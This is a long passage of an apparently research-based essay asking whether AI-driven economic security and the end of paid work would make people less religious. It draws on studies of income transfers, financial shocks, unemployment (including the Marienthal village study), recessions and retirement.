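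Stolz and colleagues estimate that the whole transition takes close to 250 years. No survey covers nearly that long, so they took 17 countries with at least five surveys over 40 years, arranged them from most to least religious, and assumed that all were at different stages of the same path, moving at the same average speed. The estimate will be wrong if countries move at different speeds or some turn back, as South Africa did when it became more religious on all three measures.

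Generational replacement describes how religion declines but doesn't explain why young people are less religious. Security, education and weaker communities could each be the reason. David Voas, who developed the original theory of the secular transition, said in *Religion is declining worldwide in a predictable sequence, study argues* (Religion News Service) that decline is clearly happening but "It's not so clear why." In the same article, the sociologist Landon Schnabel objected that religion may swing like a pendulum between institutions and individuals. A swing that takes centuries would look like a permanent decline in 40 years of surveys.

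### How slowly security would work

To estimate how long security would take to make a country less religious if it affected only children, suppose that everyone becomes an adult at 18 and dies at 78, that every age group is the same size, and that nobody changes their mind about religion after 18. Suppose also that AI makes everyone secure in 2040, when 80% of adults call religion important, and that only 50% of people who grow up after that do.

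| Year | Adults who grew up secure | Adults who call religion important |
|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 0% | 80% |
| 2058 | 0% | 80% |
| 2068 | 17% | 75% |
| 2088 | 50% | 65% |
| 2118 | 100% | 50% |

From 2058, the share of people who call religion important falls by half a percentage point a year. The decline could continue after 2118, because people who grew up secure would have less religion to pass on. If the share fell by the same proportion with each generation, only about 31% of the next generation would call religion important.

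Real countries sometimes become less religious faster than generational replacement alone can explain. About a sixth of American adults are replaced every ten years. If three-quarters of those who died called religion important and only 40% of new adults did, the national share would fall by about six points in a decade. In Gallup's surveys, it fell by 17 points between 2015 and 2025. Millions of people who were already adults must therefore have changed their answers, even though religion is usually stable after childhood. Hackett reports that the share of people in Chile with a religious affiliation fell by 17 points between 2010 and 2020. That also looks too fast for replacement alone.

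These adults had not suddenly become secure, so something else probably changed their minds. An abrupt religious decline in the 2030s would therefore be poor evidence that abundance from AI had caused it. Another possible cause is contact with the technology itself, which researchers have studied by looking at the spread of robots, for example.

### A threshold, after which security matters less

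Molteni offers a possible explanation for why secure countries are much less religious than insecure ones, even though there is only weak evidence that countries become less religious as they become more secure. He thinks a society has to become much safer before parents stop trying to pass on religion. After that, religion keeps declining because each generation has less of it to teach, and further gains in security add little. A country that went from Rwanda's conditions to Sweden's would therefore probably become less religious, but a difference as small as that between France and Belgium wouldn't matter.

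Such a threshold would explain why human development predicts religiosity best among the poorest countries and hardly at all among similar ones, and why recessions rarely bring religion back. Earthquakes and pandemics can make people more religious for a while, but Molteni thinks the increase occurs mostly among those who already had some religion, since people who never learned to pray have no habit to return to. The idea is hard to test, however, because nobody has said in advance how secure a country must be to pass the threshold.

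If Molteni is right, abundance from AI could start a religious decline in Niger or Mali, but the decline might take much of the following century to become obvious. The outcome in Muslim-majority countries is harder to predict. Many have already reached a middling level of development without much secularization, and Molteni thinks Islam there is too closely tied to people's identity for security to explain whether they keep it. Stolz and colleagues do find that younger Muslims attend worship less and rate religion as less important, but they find almost no loss of affiliation.

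### Why the world may not become less religious

Even if every country secularized, the world as a whole might not, because religious countries could grow faster. For example, suppose a secular country and a religious one have 100 million people each. If 30% of people in the first are religious and 90% in the second, 60% of their combined population is religious. Over thirty years, religiosity falls by ten percentage points in each country, while the religious country's population doubles and the secular country's stays the same. The two countries then have 180 million religious people out of 300 million, which is still 60%.

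The most religious countries have the highest birth rates, so Stolz and colleagues accept that the world could become more religious in the short or medium term. They expect their model to hold only in the long run.

Birth rates can stay high among religious groups in a secure country, so security would not necessarily remove this demographic advantage. In Israel, very religious Jews have more children than secular ones, and younger Israelis are now about as religious as their elders. This makes Israel one of the main exceptions to the three-stage model. A generous income that didn't depend on work would make large families easier to afford. Very religious groups could then grow for generations while most other people lost their religion, provided enough of the groups' children stayed in them.

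## Does giving people money change their religious practice?

Economists have used natural experiments to separate the effect of money on religion from the other changes that come with a country's economic growth. Extra money led people to attend services more often in Ecuador and less often in the United States. In Indonesia, Brazil and the United States, people who suddenly lost money turned to religion more or moved to a stricter church.

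Nearly all of this evidence is about how adults react within a few years, so it is a better guide to what might happen soon after a government guaranteed everyone an income than to the slower effects of growing up with material security.

### Extra money in Ecuador and the United States

Ecuador's government pays poor families $35 a month. Families were supposed to send their children to school and to health checks, but officials did not enforce this at the time, so the payment worked much like a small basic income for the poor. A family qualified if it was among the poorest 40% on a wealth index based on things like running water and the parents' schooling. In 2009 the government switched to a new index, so some families near the cutoff gained the payment and others lost it.

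About two years later, Buser surveyed 2,645 families close to the eligibility cutoff in three cities (*The Effect of Income on Religiousness*, 2014). Families just below the cutoff were almost exactly as poor as those just above it, and no family could have aimed for a qualifying score, because nobody outside the government knew how the index worked. So any difference in religion between the two groups is probably due to the money, which was about 12% of a typical family's spending.

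Families who received the payment went to about 1.7 more services a month, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from a quarter of that to nearly twice as much. They were also about 6.5 percentage points more likely to be evangelical, but this result was weaker and disappeared in one version of the analysis. The mothers who answered the survey also rated their families' religiousness from 0 to 10, and the payment made no clear difference to their ratings.

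Families that gained the payment attended services about three more times a month than similar families that had never had it, but families that lost it attended about as often as those that kept it. Perhaps people who have settled into a congregation keep going out of habit or to see their friends.

*Identifying the causal effect of income on religiosity* (Silveus and Stoddard, 2020) estimated how income affected the religiosity of 7,039 young Americans who earned less than $45,000 a year. It used differences in the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up the wages of low earners, mainly parents. The amount depends on the year, the number of children and the state. In 2015, a family with two children could get up to $5,572 from the federal government. The District of Columbia added up to about $2,200, and Louisiana less than $200.

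Each extra $1,000 a year led them to attend 0.6 to 0.9 fewer services a year, from an average of about 18. Fewer of them went every week and more went only a few times a year, but they did not stop going altogether. They considered religion as important as before. Simply comparing people with higher and lower incomes in the same survey showed almost no relationship, possibly because religion can also raise people's incomes, for example by introducing them to employers.

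Only people with earnings can get the credit, so it might have kept them away from church by encouraging them to work more, but the result barely changed when Silveus and Stoddard accounted for working hours. They also found no clear effect on graduates or childless men, for whom the credit matters little, which makes it less likely that generous states differed in some other way that affected religion. The size of the effect is less certain, because it fell by about half when they calculated each family's credit from the number of children it had two years earlier.

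The effect was much larger in Ecuador, where $420 a year increased attendance by about 20 services a year. In the United States, $1,000 reduced attendance by less than one service a year. The difference in size is partly because $420 meant much more to the Ecuadorian families, who spent only about $2.20 per person per day.

### Sudden losses in Indonesia, Brazil and the United States

During the Asian financial crisis of 1997 and 1998, the Indonesian rupiah fell from 2,400 to 16,000 per dollar, and food prices rose to 2.6 times their previous level. Rice farmers suffered less than most people because they could sell their crop for more, while civil servants suffered more because they had salaries fixed by law. *Club Goods and Group Identity* (Chen 2008) used this contrast to study 8,140 households before and after the crisis.

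Households became about 2% more likely to increase their communal Koran study for every dollar that their monthly non-food spending per person fell. The average household cut this spending by $4.70, from $7.34, which at that rate made it about 9% more likely to increase its study. Harder-hit families also moved more of their children to Islamic schools, even though these charged higher fees. A short crisis could therefore affect the next generation's religion.

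Chen could rule out some simple explanations. Harder-hit households worked slightly longer hours, so they were not filling empty time. They did not take part more in other community activities, so they were not just looking for company. And families who had lost an infant did not increase their Koran study. This last finding fits poorly with Norris and Inglehart's theory that religion relieves anxiety about survival, though the theory is more about the conditions people grow up in than about a single bereavement.

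Brazil cut its import tariffs sharply in the early 1990s, which hurt regions whose industries had relied on them. *Stop Suffering* (Costa, Marcantonio and Rocha, 2017) used census data to compare 412 regions. Where the cuts reduced expected earnings by 10%, the share of working-age people who were Pentecostal rose by about 1.2 percentage points between 1991 and 2000. Pentecostals are Protestants who emphasize miracles and direct experience of the Holy Spirit, and they are the largest group of evangelicals in Latin America. The share of people with any religion did not change and the Catholic share probably fell, so people seem to have switched churches.

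This is weak evidence against the idea that hardship makes people more religious. About 97% of Brazilians already had a religion in 1991, so the share could hardly rise, and people who move to a church that asks for more time and money are arguably becoming more religious. A later version of the study, *Stop suffering! Economic downturns and pentecostal upsurge* (2018), found that the conversions persisted through the following decade. However, expected earnings depend on both the chance of having any earnings and the amount earned, so the results don't show whether people converted because they had less money or because they had lost their jobs.

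Orman (2019), in *Religiosity and Financial Crises in the United States*, found that attendance at religious services, prayer and the strength of religious feeling rose among two groups of Americans during financial crises: farm workers in areas where many farmers could not repay their debts in the 1980s, and people in housing-related jobs in areas where house prices collapsed after 2007. Lachance (2016), in *Researcher sets out to prove link between religiosity and financial crises*, reported that people in the same counties with steady pay changed very little. Ordinary recessions had no such effect, and attendance returned to its earlier trend once prices recovered.

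| Study | Change in money | People | Attendance or practice | Belief, importance or affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buser, Ecuador | Gain of $35 a month | 2,645 poor urban families | About 1.7 more services a month | No clear change in self-rated religiousness; perhaps 6.5 points more likely to be evangelical |
| Silveus and Stoddard, United States | Gain of $1,000 a year | 7,039 young low earners | 0.6 to 0.9 fewer services a year | No change in the importance of religion |
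| Chen, Indonesia | Loss of $1 a month per person in non-food spending | 8,140 households | About 2% more likely to increase Koran study | Not measured directly |
| Costa and colleagues, Brazil | Loss of 10% of expected earnings | 412 regions | Not measured | Pentecostal share up about 1.2 points; no change in the share with any religion |
| Orman, United States | Farm and housing crises | Workers in the affected industries | Attendance and prayer rose | Religious feeling grew stronger |

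### Insurance from a congregation

People's use of their congregation as insurance could explain the findings of the three studies of losses and the American study of the tax credit. People who have just lost money would need the congregation's help and take part more, while those with a more generous government benefit would need that help less.

The best evidence for this comes from Indonesia, where Chen found that hardship had about an 80% smaller effect on Koran study in places where people could borrow from a bank or a microfinance lender. If people had mainly wanted comfort, access to credit should not have mattered so much. Koran study also seems to have helped households. Those that increased it were 50% less likely to need charity or credit for basic needs three months later, compared with 5% for households that didn't take part.

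Religious groups in Indonesia often helped people who joined after their losses, unlike ordinary insurance, which doesn't cover losses from before someone bought it. That explains why people turned to these groups during the crisis, but not why anyone who was doing well would stay. Chen thinks social pressure kept them in. People told him they attended partly to avoid being shamed by their neighbours.

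State support may determine how much people need this kind of help. Rettl (2025) argues in *Turning Away from the State* that Brazilians turned to churches after trade shocks because the state was too weak to protect them. Americans have more public support than Brazilians had in the 1990s but less than most Europeans, which may be why even a modest tax credit made some difference.

Insurance from a congregation can't explain everything, because American farmers also prayed more often, and praying alone at home doesn't get people loans from their neighbours. The farmers may have wanted comfort or hoped that God would help them.

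### Insurance from God

An experiment in Ghana was designed to distinguish between help from the congregation and help from God. For *God Insures Those Who Pay?* (2020), Auriol, Lassebie and colleagues recruited 1,070 members of Pentecostal churches in Accra. They gave some members free funeral insurance for a year, which paid about $265 (in 2015) if the member or a relative died. A second group heard about the policy but did not get it, and a third heard nothing about it. The members then decided in private how to divide a sum of money, a little less than an average day's income, between themselves and their church. They also decided how to divide money between themselves and a charity for street children, and between themselves and a national day of prayer.

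It is not obvious in advance what insurance should do to giving. In the researchers' model, a member with income Y gives an amount g to the church and has a probability π of suffering a loss D. If the loss happens, the church provides help worth l(g), which is greater for people who have given more. The member chooses g to make this sum as large as possible:

(1 − π) · u(Y − g) + π · u(Y − g − D + l(g)) + θ · f(g)

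Here u is the benefit of ordinary spending, f is the benefit of giving for its own sake, and θ is how much the member cares about religion. Insurance makes the loss D smaller, so the member can afford to give more but needs the church's help less. Giving falls if one more dollar given would have brought more than a dollar of extra help in a crisis, and rises otherwise.

In ordinary weeks, insured members gave their church about 6 percentage points less of the sum than members who had only heard about the policy. They also gave less to the street children and the day of prayer, by similar amounts, which would not be expected if members gave to the church only to earn help from the congregation. Auriol and colleagues conclude that members also gave in the hope that God would protect them from misfortune. Pentecostal preachers in Ghana often promise such protection, and one told his congregation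 that an offering was "comprehensive assurance".

Insured members did not give reliably less than members who had heard nothing about insurance. So part of the gap may exist because people who had just discussed death, and received no policy, gave more than they otherwise would have. The effect also reversed among 221 members who took part during revival weeks, when churches hold daily services and appeal for money. Insured members gave more in those weeks. The model can explain this, because people who already give a great deal gain little extra protection from another dollar, so insurance mostly makes them feel richer and give more. But the people who came in those weeks may also have been different.

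The experiment measured a few gifts made on a single day, so it can't show whether insured people would go to church less. But it suggests that financial protection could weaken a religious motive as well as a social one, at least among people who expect God to look after their finances.

### The cost of taking part

Insurance does not explain why extra money made Ecuadorians attend church more often. Buser suggests that taking part in a church is like belonging to a club, which takes time and money. Evangelical churches traditionally ask members to give a tenth of their income. For a family that spends $297 a month, the average in his survey, that is about $30, slightly less than the $35 payment. Poor families might also stay away because they can't afford bus fares or decent clothes for church, though his survey did not cover this.

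Some of Buser's results fit this explanation well. The payment raised the share of families who were evangelical by about 14 percentage points, but only among those who rated themselves as more religious than average. These families may have already wanted to join but been unable to afford it. But attendance rose about as much among less religious families as among more religious ones. Catholic Mass costs little, so many of the less religious families may have gone more often for social reasons. Buser thinks money might make services more enjoyable by raising a family's standing in its congregation, perhaps because the family can donate more.

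Cost is not the main obstacle to religious practice everywhere. Indonesians who lost money turned to expensive Islamic schools, and poorer Brazilians joined Pentecostal churches. A strict church may save its members money. In Brazil, Pentecostals gave away a larger share of their spending than Catholics but spent a smaller share on what Costa and colleagues class as sinful, luxury or frivolous goods. If a father drinks heavily, joining could leave his family more money for food, even after donations.

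The studies contradict each other less than they first seem to. A very poor family would attend more if a small gain made it easier to take part, or if a disaster left them needing help. In the United States, few people are too poor to attend an ordinary service, so extra money mainly reduces their need for help.

Ecuadorian families who lost the payment were less likely to be evangelical, while Brazilians who lost earnings were more likely to become Pentecostal. The Ecuadorian result on affiliation is fairly weak, so these findings may not really conflict. If they do, one possible explanation is that losing $35 a month was enough to make a tithe unaffordable but not enough to make a family depend on its church. In Brazil, whole regions lost income at once, so relatives and neighbours had less to spare, and a large church may have been the best remaining source of help. That would fit the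 finding that the biggest Pentecostal churches gained most from the downturn.

### Basic-income trials and lottery wins

The best-known basic-income trials and lottery studies mostly measured work, health and well-being, and none made religion a main outcome. In 2017 and 2018, for example, Finland paid 2,000 unemployed people €560 a month whether or not they looked for work. The recipients worked slightly more than a comparison group and reported higher life satisfaction and less mental strain.

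In a trial by the research group OpenResearch, 1,000 people on low incomes in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month for three years. They worked about 1.3 hours less a week than people who received $50 a month, and spent much of the extra time on leisure. Their mental health improved at first, but this faded by the second year. The economists Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini found that Swedish lottery players who had won large prizes were more satisfied with their lives even a decade or more later, though not clearly happier from day to day.

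We can learn little about religion from these results, but they make a rapid change seem unlikely. An extra 1.3 hours a week is barely enough time to travel to one service and attend it. People also did not become so unhappy that they would obviously need a new source of comfort, although life satisfaction is not the same as meaning. Participants in a three-year trial know that the money will stop, so they have good reason to keep their jobs and stay on good terms with people who might help them later. Researchers could learn much more, at little cost, by asking participants in future trials how often they attend services and pray.

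### What a guaranteed income would probably do

A guaranteed income would give people more to spend, as Ecuador's payment did, and limit how much they could lose, as Ghana's insurance did.

In a poor country, church attendance would probably rise at first among families who want to take part but struggle to afford it. The rise might be smaller than in Ecuador, because a payment that everyone receives doesn't raise one family's standing above another's. As people came to trust the payment, they would need their congregation less in a crisis, and some would attend less. The effect of banks in Indonesia suggests that this decline could be larger than the initial rise. A street vendor who became secure at 40 might therefore go to church more for several years and then gradually less, while his beliefs changed little.

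In a rich country, a guaranteed income would most likely lead poorer people to attend services somewhat less often, without much change in how important religion is to them. If the American estimate held for larger sums, an extra $12,000 a year would lead a low earner to attend about 7 to 11 fewer services a year. That probably overstates the effect, because the tax credit was always much smaller than this and people who seldom attend can't cut back much. The effect should be smaller still in countries like Denmark, where the state already protects people well. There is no comparable evidence for people with high incomes, but most of them have savings and private insurance, so a guaranteed income would change little for them while they kept their jobs.

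A guaranteed income could affect religion more by preventing severe losses than by making people richer. American farmers returned to their old habits once prices recovered, but many Brazilian converts did not. If a guaranteed income had protected Brazilian workers in the 1990s, Pentecostal churches would probably have grown more slowly, more people would have remained Catholic, and about as many Brazilians would have had a religion.

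## Do people who lose their jobs become more religious?

The Brazilians who became Pentecostals in the 1990s may have converted because they had lost their jobs or only because they earned less, so research on unemployed people is a better guide to what losing work does. In Britain and Germany, researchers who followed people over several years found that losing a job did not make them noticeably more religious. Religious people seem to suffer less from unemployment than others, but that doesn't mean unemployment makes people more religious.

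### A village without work

Marienthal, the Austrian village that Marie Jahoda helped study, is a rare case of a whole community losing its work at once. Its textile factory closed in stages between July 1929 and February 1930. Researchers worked there from November 1931 to May 1932, according to the University of Graz's *The Marienthal Study*. By then nobody had a job in 367 of the 478 households, and people were living on about a quarter of normal wages.

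*Marienthal*, by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, found that the men did less when they had more free time. The researchers asked villagers to write down what they did in each hour of the day. One man remembered waking his children for school, fetching wood and going off into a field to avoid discussing lunch with his wife. Then he wrote, "In the meantime midday comes around." The researchers also hid at a window and counted how often people stopped as they walked along the main street. About two-thirds of the men stopped at least twice, compared with only one in six women.

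Most clubs shrank too. Between 1927 and 1931 the Social Democratic Party lost a third of its local members and the German nationalist athletic club lost half, although both charged unemployed members almost nothing. Loans from the workers' library fell by 49% in two years, even though the library had stopped charging for them.

Jahoda and colleagues recorded much less about religion. Most villagers were Catholic, but Marienthal had no church, so they worshipped in the next town, and nobody counted them. A Catholic official said that fewer people from the village were coming to Catholic meetings. But one Catholic organization, Happy Childhood, grew considerably. It ran a nursery school, and the workers' nursery had closed because it could no longer pay a teacher. A socialist cremation society also grew, since a small subscription spared families the cost of a funeral. Jahoda and colleagues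 concluded that people now joined organizations less out of conviction and more for financial reasons. The Indonesians who joined Koran study groups partly as insurance had a similar motive. The evidence from Marienthal gives little support to the idea that people without work look for meaning in religion.

Sunday also lost much of its importance. The fortnightly day when unemployment payments arrived mattered more, and children looked forward to it as if it were a holiday. A weekly day of rest evidently meant less to people who had no work to rest from, which is a problem for Koppel's hope that the Sabbath could structure a life without jobs.

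Marienthal was an unlikely place for a religious revival, however. About 80% of its voters supported the Social Democrats, it had a Society of Free Thinkers, and 11% of the inhabitants belonged to no religion. The researchers described socialist clubs in much more detail than Catholic ones. Clavey (2019) argues in *Resiliency or Resignation* that admirers of the study have largely overlooked its political origins.

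The loss of work also can't be separated from poverty there. Jahoda and colleagues classed families by how they were coping. The families they called "unbroken" had an average of 34 schillings a month for each man, or for the equivalent number of women and children, while the "apathetic" families had 19. A difference of five schillings could determine whether a family mended its children's shoes or kept the children at home.

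### Comparing people with and without jobs

*Religion and Labor* (2017) found that unemployed men attended religious services less often than employed men, while unemployed women attended more often than employed women. In a survey that has followed a group of Americans since 1979, unemployed men attended 22% less often and unemployed women 72% more often. In a survey of older Americans, unemployed men attended 18% less often and unemployed women 16% more often.

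Attendance at religious services had no further connection with how long people had been out of work. If people gradually lost their sense of meaning while unemployed and turned to religion to replace it, those unemployed longest should have attended most.

Unemployed people in Europe attend religious services and pray about as often as everyone else. In the 21-country survey used in *Deliver Us from Evil* (Clark and Lelkes, 2005), 27% of unemployed people attended services at least once a month, compared with 28% of the whole sample, and 35% prayed weekly, compared with 37%.

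The sociologists Tim Immerzeel and Frank van Tubergen used surveys from 2002 to 2008 to compare people in 26 European countries, and found that those in insecure jobs were more religious than others. Molteni cites the study as evidence that insecure work or unemployment goes with higher religiosity. But *Religiosity in times of insecurity* (Healy and Breen, 2014) reports that the study found unemployed people were less religious and attended services less often.

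Immerzeel and van Tubergen also found that adults who had grown up with unemployed parents were more religious. This fits the existential security thesis better than the idea that people turn to religion because they miss the meaning work gave them, since the children had no jobs to lose but had probably lost some security at home. In a society where nobody worked but everyone had enough, children would not grow up with that insecurity, so their parents' joblessness might not make them more religious.

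Healy and Breen's own study covered Ireland, Spain and Portugal from 2002 to 2012. People who had ever been unemployed for three months or more rated themselves as less religious, prayed less often and attended services less often. The gap in self-rated religiosity was about 0.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, after accounting for age, sex, education and several other characteristics. But in a study of immigrants in Europe that Healy and Breen also describe, the unemployed were more religious, perhaps because newcomers have fewer relatives and fewer public benefits to rely on.

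### Following people as they lose their jobs

These comparisons can be misleading if religious people are more or less likely than others to lose their jobs. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 workers go to church, and that friends in the congregation help some of them keep their jobs. If 5% of the churchgoers and 10% of the others lose their jobs, 15 of the 85 unemployed people (18%) will be churchgoers, compared with 31% of those still working. Unemployment would seem to make people less religious, even though nobody had become less religious. Clark and Lelkes found that religious Europeans were less likely to be unemployed than similar people without a religion.

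Panel surveys avoid this problem by following the same people over time. In the British and German panels that Molteni analysed, losing a job did not make people more religious. Only the death of a partner did, and the effect was small. Storm found in the British panel that people became a little less religious when their household income rose, but did not become more religious when it fell.

Clark and Lelkes had earlier looked at the same British panel from 1991 to 2002. Between one set of interviews and the next, about 17% of people began to attend services more often. Neither men nor women who had become unemployed were significantly more likely to do so, to adopt a religion, or to say that their beliefs made more difference to their lives. Women whose husbands had died went to church more, though they said their beliefs mattered less than before. Some may have been looking for company.

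This is much better evidence about job loss than the comparisons, but it has gaps. The interviewers sometimes waited years before asking about religion again, so they would have missed someone who prayed hard for three months and stopped after finding a job. Clark and Lelkes also looked only for increases in religiosity, so their method would not have shown whether unemployment kept some believers from becoming less religious.

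Britain and Germany are also fairly secular, which may matter. During the first wave of COVID-19 in Italy, people with a case in the family attended services and prayed more than others, but only if they had had a religious upbringing, according to Molteni. If unemployment has the same effect, it might make a small group of people more religious in Britain and a much larger group in Nigeria or the Philippines. Nobody seems to have followed people through job loss in a highly religious country.

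### Whether religion softens the blow

Religious people seem to cope better with unemployment. Lechner and Leopold (2015), in *Religious Attendance Buffers the Impact of Unemployment on Life Satisfaction*, followed 5,446 Germans for up to three years after they lost their jobs. The more often people attended religious services, the less their life satisfaction fell. Only those who attended every week adapted to being unemployed.

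Clark and Lelkes found a similar benefit across Europe. Unemployment reduced the life satisfaction of Catholics and Protestants only about half as much as that of people with no religion. The benefit came from belonging to a religion, and frequent attendance or prayer added nothing. They then checked this result in the British panel. Religious women seemed to suffer less from unemployment than other women, but the difference shrank and was no longer statistically significant when they compared each woman with her earlier self. They found no benefit for British men. The German study, which also followed individuals, is therefore the stronger evidence that religion helps.

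Church Times' *Study finds benefits to churchgoing* (2017) reported on a review by the What Works Centre for Wellbeing, a British research organization. The review concluded that weekly worship offset some of the harm that unemployment did to people's well-being, while membership of other community or social groups did not. This supports Koppel's view that religion offers something a hobby can't. But worshippers may differ from members of other groups in other ways. They may have closer families, for example, and the review found that people with plenty of support from friends or relatives suffered less.

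Friendship probably doesn't explain all of religion's benefit, because religion did not help equally with every misfortune. Catholics who divorced were unhappier than divorced people with no religion, while divorced Protestants were happier. Clark and Lelkes point out that if friends were the explanation, Catholics' friends would have to support them after a dismissal but shun them after a divorce. Even then, the friends' reaction would depend on religion, because divorce, unlike losing a job, breaks a rule of the Catholic Church. People may find comfort in a congregation only if it does not blame them for what happened.

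Even if being religious helps people cope with losing a job, that doesn't imply that losing a job makes people religious, a distinction Molteni also makes. Someone with no religious background may not know that religion would help, and may be unable to believe in God just because believing would be useful. If Lechner and Leopold are right that only weekly worshippers adapt to unemployment, attending once or twice might not help newcomers enough for them to return.

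Because religion comforts people who are out of work, unemployment could appear to make people more religious even if it doesn't. In the European survey, unemployed Protestants were less likely to be actively looking for work than unemployed people without a religion. Clark and Lelkes think this is because the Protestants minded unemployment less. If they stayed unemployed for longer as a result, religious people would make up a growing share of the long-term unemployed without anyone changing their beliefs.

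The end of paid work might do more to help religious communities keep members than gain new ones. A congregation that loses 2% of its members a year will have about half of them left after 35 years, while one that loses 1% will still have 70%. Nobody has shown that unemployment slows departures, but researchers could easily check this with existing panel surveys.

### Recessions

In Pew Research Center surveys, 39% of Americans said they attended religious services weekly in both January 2007 and February 2009, although the US stock market lost about half its value in between (Heimlich 2009, *Losing Wealth, Finding God?*). Some journalists had reported during the financial crisis that churches were filling up, as journalists regularly do in recessions, when many people lose their jobs at once.

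National figures like these can rule out a general return to church, but they provide little evidence about people who lost their jobs. US unemployment rose by about four percentage points between the two surveys, or between 2% and 3% of all adults. Even if a fifth of these people had started going to church every week, the national figure would have risen by only about half a point, too little for a survey to detect. So the unchanged average is compatible with Orman's finding that attendance rose among the farmers and housing workers whom financial crises hit hardest.

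Ireland, Spain and Portugal had a much worse crisis. Unemployment rose from 4% to nearly 15% in Ireland and passed 26% in Spain. Governments in all three countries raised taxes and cut public spending, so people who kept their jobs also had reason to feel insecure. Healy and Breen found that from 2008 onwards, each measure of religiosity either fell or did not change significantly. The Irish rated themselves about half a point less religious than before on the ten-point scale, and they also prayed and attended services less often.

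Child abuse scandals in the Catholic Church were another likely cause of the Irish decline. In a 2011 poll, only 24% of people had a favourable impression of the Church, and most of those with an unfavourable one gave child abuse as the main reason. The scandals could have hidden a small effect of unemployment. Religiosity was also falling as younger generations replaced older ones, as it had before the crisis. But if losing work strongly tended to make people religious, the effect should have been visible in Spain, where so many people lost their jobs.

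Immerzeel and van Tubergen found that people attended services more in European countries with higher unemployment, although they were no more religious in other respects. People may go to church for practical help when jobs are scarce, or countries with weaker economies, such as those of southern Europe, may have more churchgoers for historical reasons.

### Shame, routine, and men and women

Jahoda argued that work gives people a timetable, status and a shared purpose. One possible reason people don't turn to religion to replace these when they lose their jobs is that unemployment makes it harder to take part. A man who is ashamed of having no job may avoid neighbours who will ask how work is going. In Healy and Breen's results, past unemployment had a stronger link with weekly attendance than with weekly prayer, which would make sense if embarrassment kept people away from church. But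 the unemployed also prayed less, which embarrassment doesn't easily explain, since people can pray alone.

Poverty, like shame, can keep people away from church. Jahoda and colleagues visited one Marienthal family on a Sunday and found the father mending the children's shoes with roofing felt. He owned only a worn-out shirt and patched trousers, because the family had turned the rest of his clothes into coats and trousers for the children. "I don't have to go out," he said, "but the children must go to school." A devout man in his position might well stay away from Mass for lack of decent clothes, which he could buy with a guaranteed income.

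The loss of routine is harder to fix with money. Azzi and Ehrenberg's model implies that people should attend religious services more when their time is worth less. The men of Marienthal had plenty of free time, but they lost the habit of doing things at a particular hour. One woman complained that her husband was always late for lunch, although he had been "as regular as clockwork" when he had a job. Services start at a fixed time and attending them takes a little planning, so people who have lost their routine may miss them even when they have nothing else to do.

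This might help to explain why unemployed American women attend religious services more often than employed women, while unemployed men attend less often than employed men. The women of Marienthal had worked all day in the factory and then done housework late into the night. When the factory closed, they still had the housework, and their days remained orderly. Many wanted to go back, not only for the wages but also because they missed being around other people. A woman in this position and her husband both have free time, but only she has a routine to fit a service into. She also has a reason to want to meet people.

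The difference could also come from who becomes unemployed rather than from how people react to unemployment. Religious women may, for example, be more likely to leave work when they have children, and then to be unemployed when they look for a job again. The British panel, which allows for such differences between people, found no increase in attendance among women who became unemployed. But American congregations may offer more to someone who is at home during the week, so the British result may not apply in the United States.

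### If hardly anyone had a job

The end of paid work would differ from ordinary unemployment because nobody would stand out for not having a job. There is good reason to think that stigma, the disapproval people face for departing from a norm, causes some of the harm of unemployment. In an earlier study, also of the British panel, Clark found that unemployment reduced people's well-being less in regions where many others were unemployed, and less if their partner was also out of work. Jahoda and colleagues similarly suspected that people elsewhere might fall into despair at a higher income than in Marienthal if they lost their jobs while their neighbours kept theirs.

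If unemployment carried less stigma, men who now avoid their congregations out of embarrassment would have no reason to stay away, so their attendance might rise towards that of employed men. But people would also be less unhappy about being out of work, so fewer would need comfort from religion. Since ordinary unemployment already has little effect on belief, unemployment with less stigma would probably have even less.

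The evidence from Marienthal suggests that removing the stigma would not be enough to restore a sense of purpose. Almost everyone there was out of work, and the men still drifted through the day. About half of them gave their occupation as "unemployed". But they were also poor, and they remembered factory life and hoped for a time that it would come back. If the factory had never reopened, their grandchildren might have thought of themselves differently.

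The village did recover some of its social life. In 1929, when people thought they were going to starve, the theatre club put on only four productions, but in 1930 it put on ten. The wrestling and football clubs disbanded and started again a year later. People were returning to things they had enjoyed before, and the records contain no sign that they took up religion. If people elsewhere behaved the same way, the end of work would bring them back to church mainly in places where they had gone before.

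## How religious are people who are secure and do not work?

Retired people with good pensions, full-time religious scholars in Israel and the citizens of Gulf oil states come closer to the AI scenario than unemployed people do, because their income depends little on what they produce. None matches it exactly. Retired people are old, many of the scholars' families are poor, and most men in the Gulf still have jobs, though often undemanding ones.

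Little evidence suggests that retiring makes people much more religious, and Americans without jobs spend most of their extra time on housework, sleep and television. The Israeli scholars do spend their days on religion, but they gave up work because they were already religious.

### Retirement

Retired people receive a pension instead of a wage, hardly anyone disapproves of them for not working, and most never need a job again. Older Americans attend services more than younger ones, which might suggest that free time or the loss of a career leads people to religion.

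Retired people may be more religious than workers more because of when they grew up than because they stopped working. Idler (2020), in *Religion and Aging in a Context of Secularization*, studied 20,091 Americans aged 24 to 107 between 2004 and 2014. Each age group attended religious services more than the next younger one, except for people in their nineties and older. But each generation has attended less than the one before it. If 40% of people born in 1945 had gone to church all their lives, compared with 25% of those born in 1985, a survey today would find retired people much more observant than workers, even if nobody had changed on retiring.

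Panel data are a better guide. *Identifying pathways to religious service attendance among older adults* used eight years of data on 13,771 Americans over 50 and tested 60 possible influences on regular attendance, including several related to work. Changes in some aspects of physical health, psychological well-being, distress and social life modestly predicted who attended regularly four years later. The paper did not single out work as an influence. Poor health could easily cancel out the effect of free time, since a retired woman who can no longer drive may miss services she now has time for.

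In *Return to Religion?*, Silverstein and Bengtson (2016) aimed to test whether some baby boomers return to religion in later life, using data from more than 500 people surveyed in nine waves between 1971 and 2006. The oldest baby boomers only turned 60 in 2006, so most of any return after retirement would appear only in later interviews.

The evidence on whether retirement lowers people's sense of purpose is mixed. Best and Hill (2020), in *What Is the Purpose in Retiring?*, surveyed 558 people in Hawaii and found that fully retired people had a lower sense of purpose than people who were still working or had partly retired. The average age was only 60, so many of the fully retired had stopped working early, some because of illness or dismissal, which could itself lower a person's sense of purpose. Best, Pfund and colleagues (2021), in *Older Adults Place Greater Importance on a Purposeful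 Retirement*, note that only some people lose purpose after retiring.

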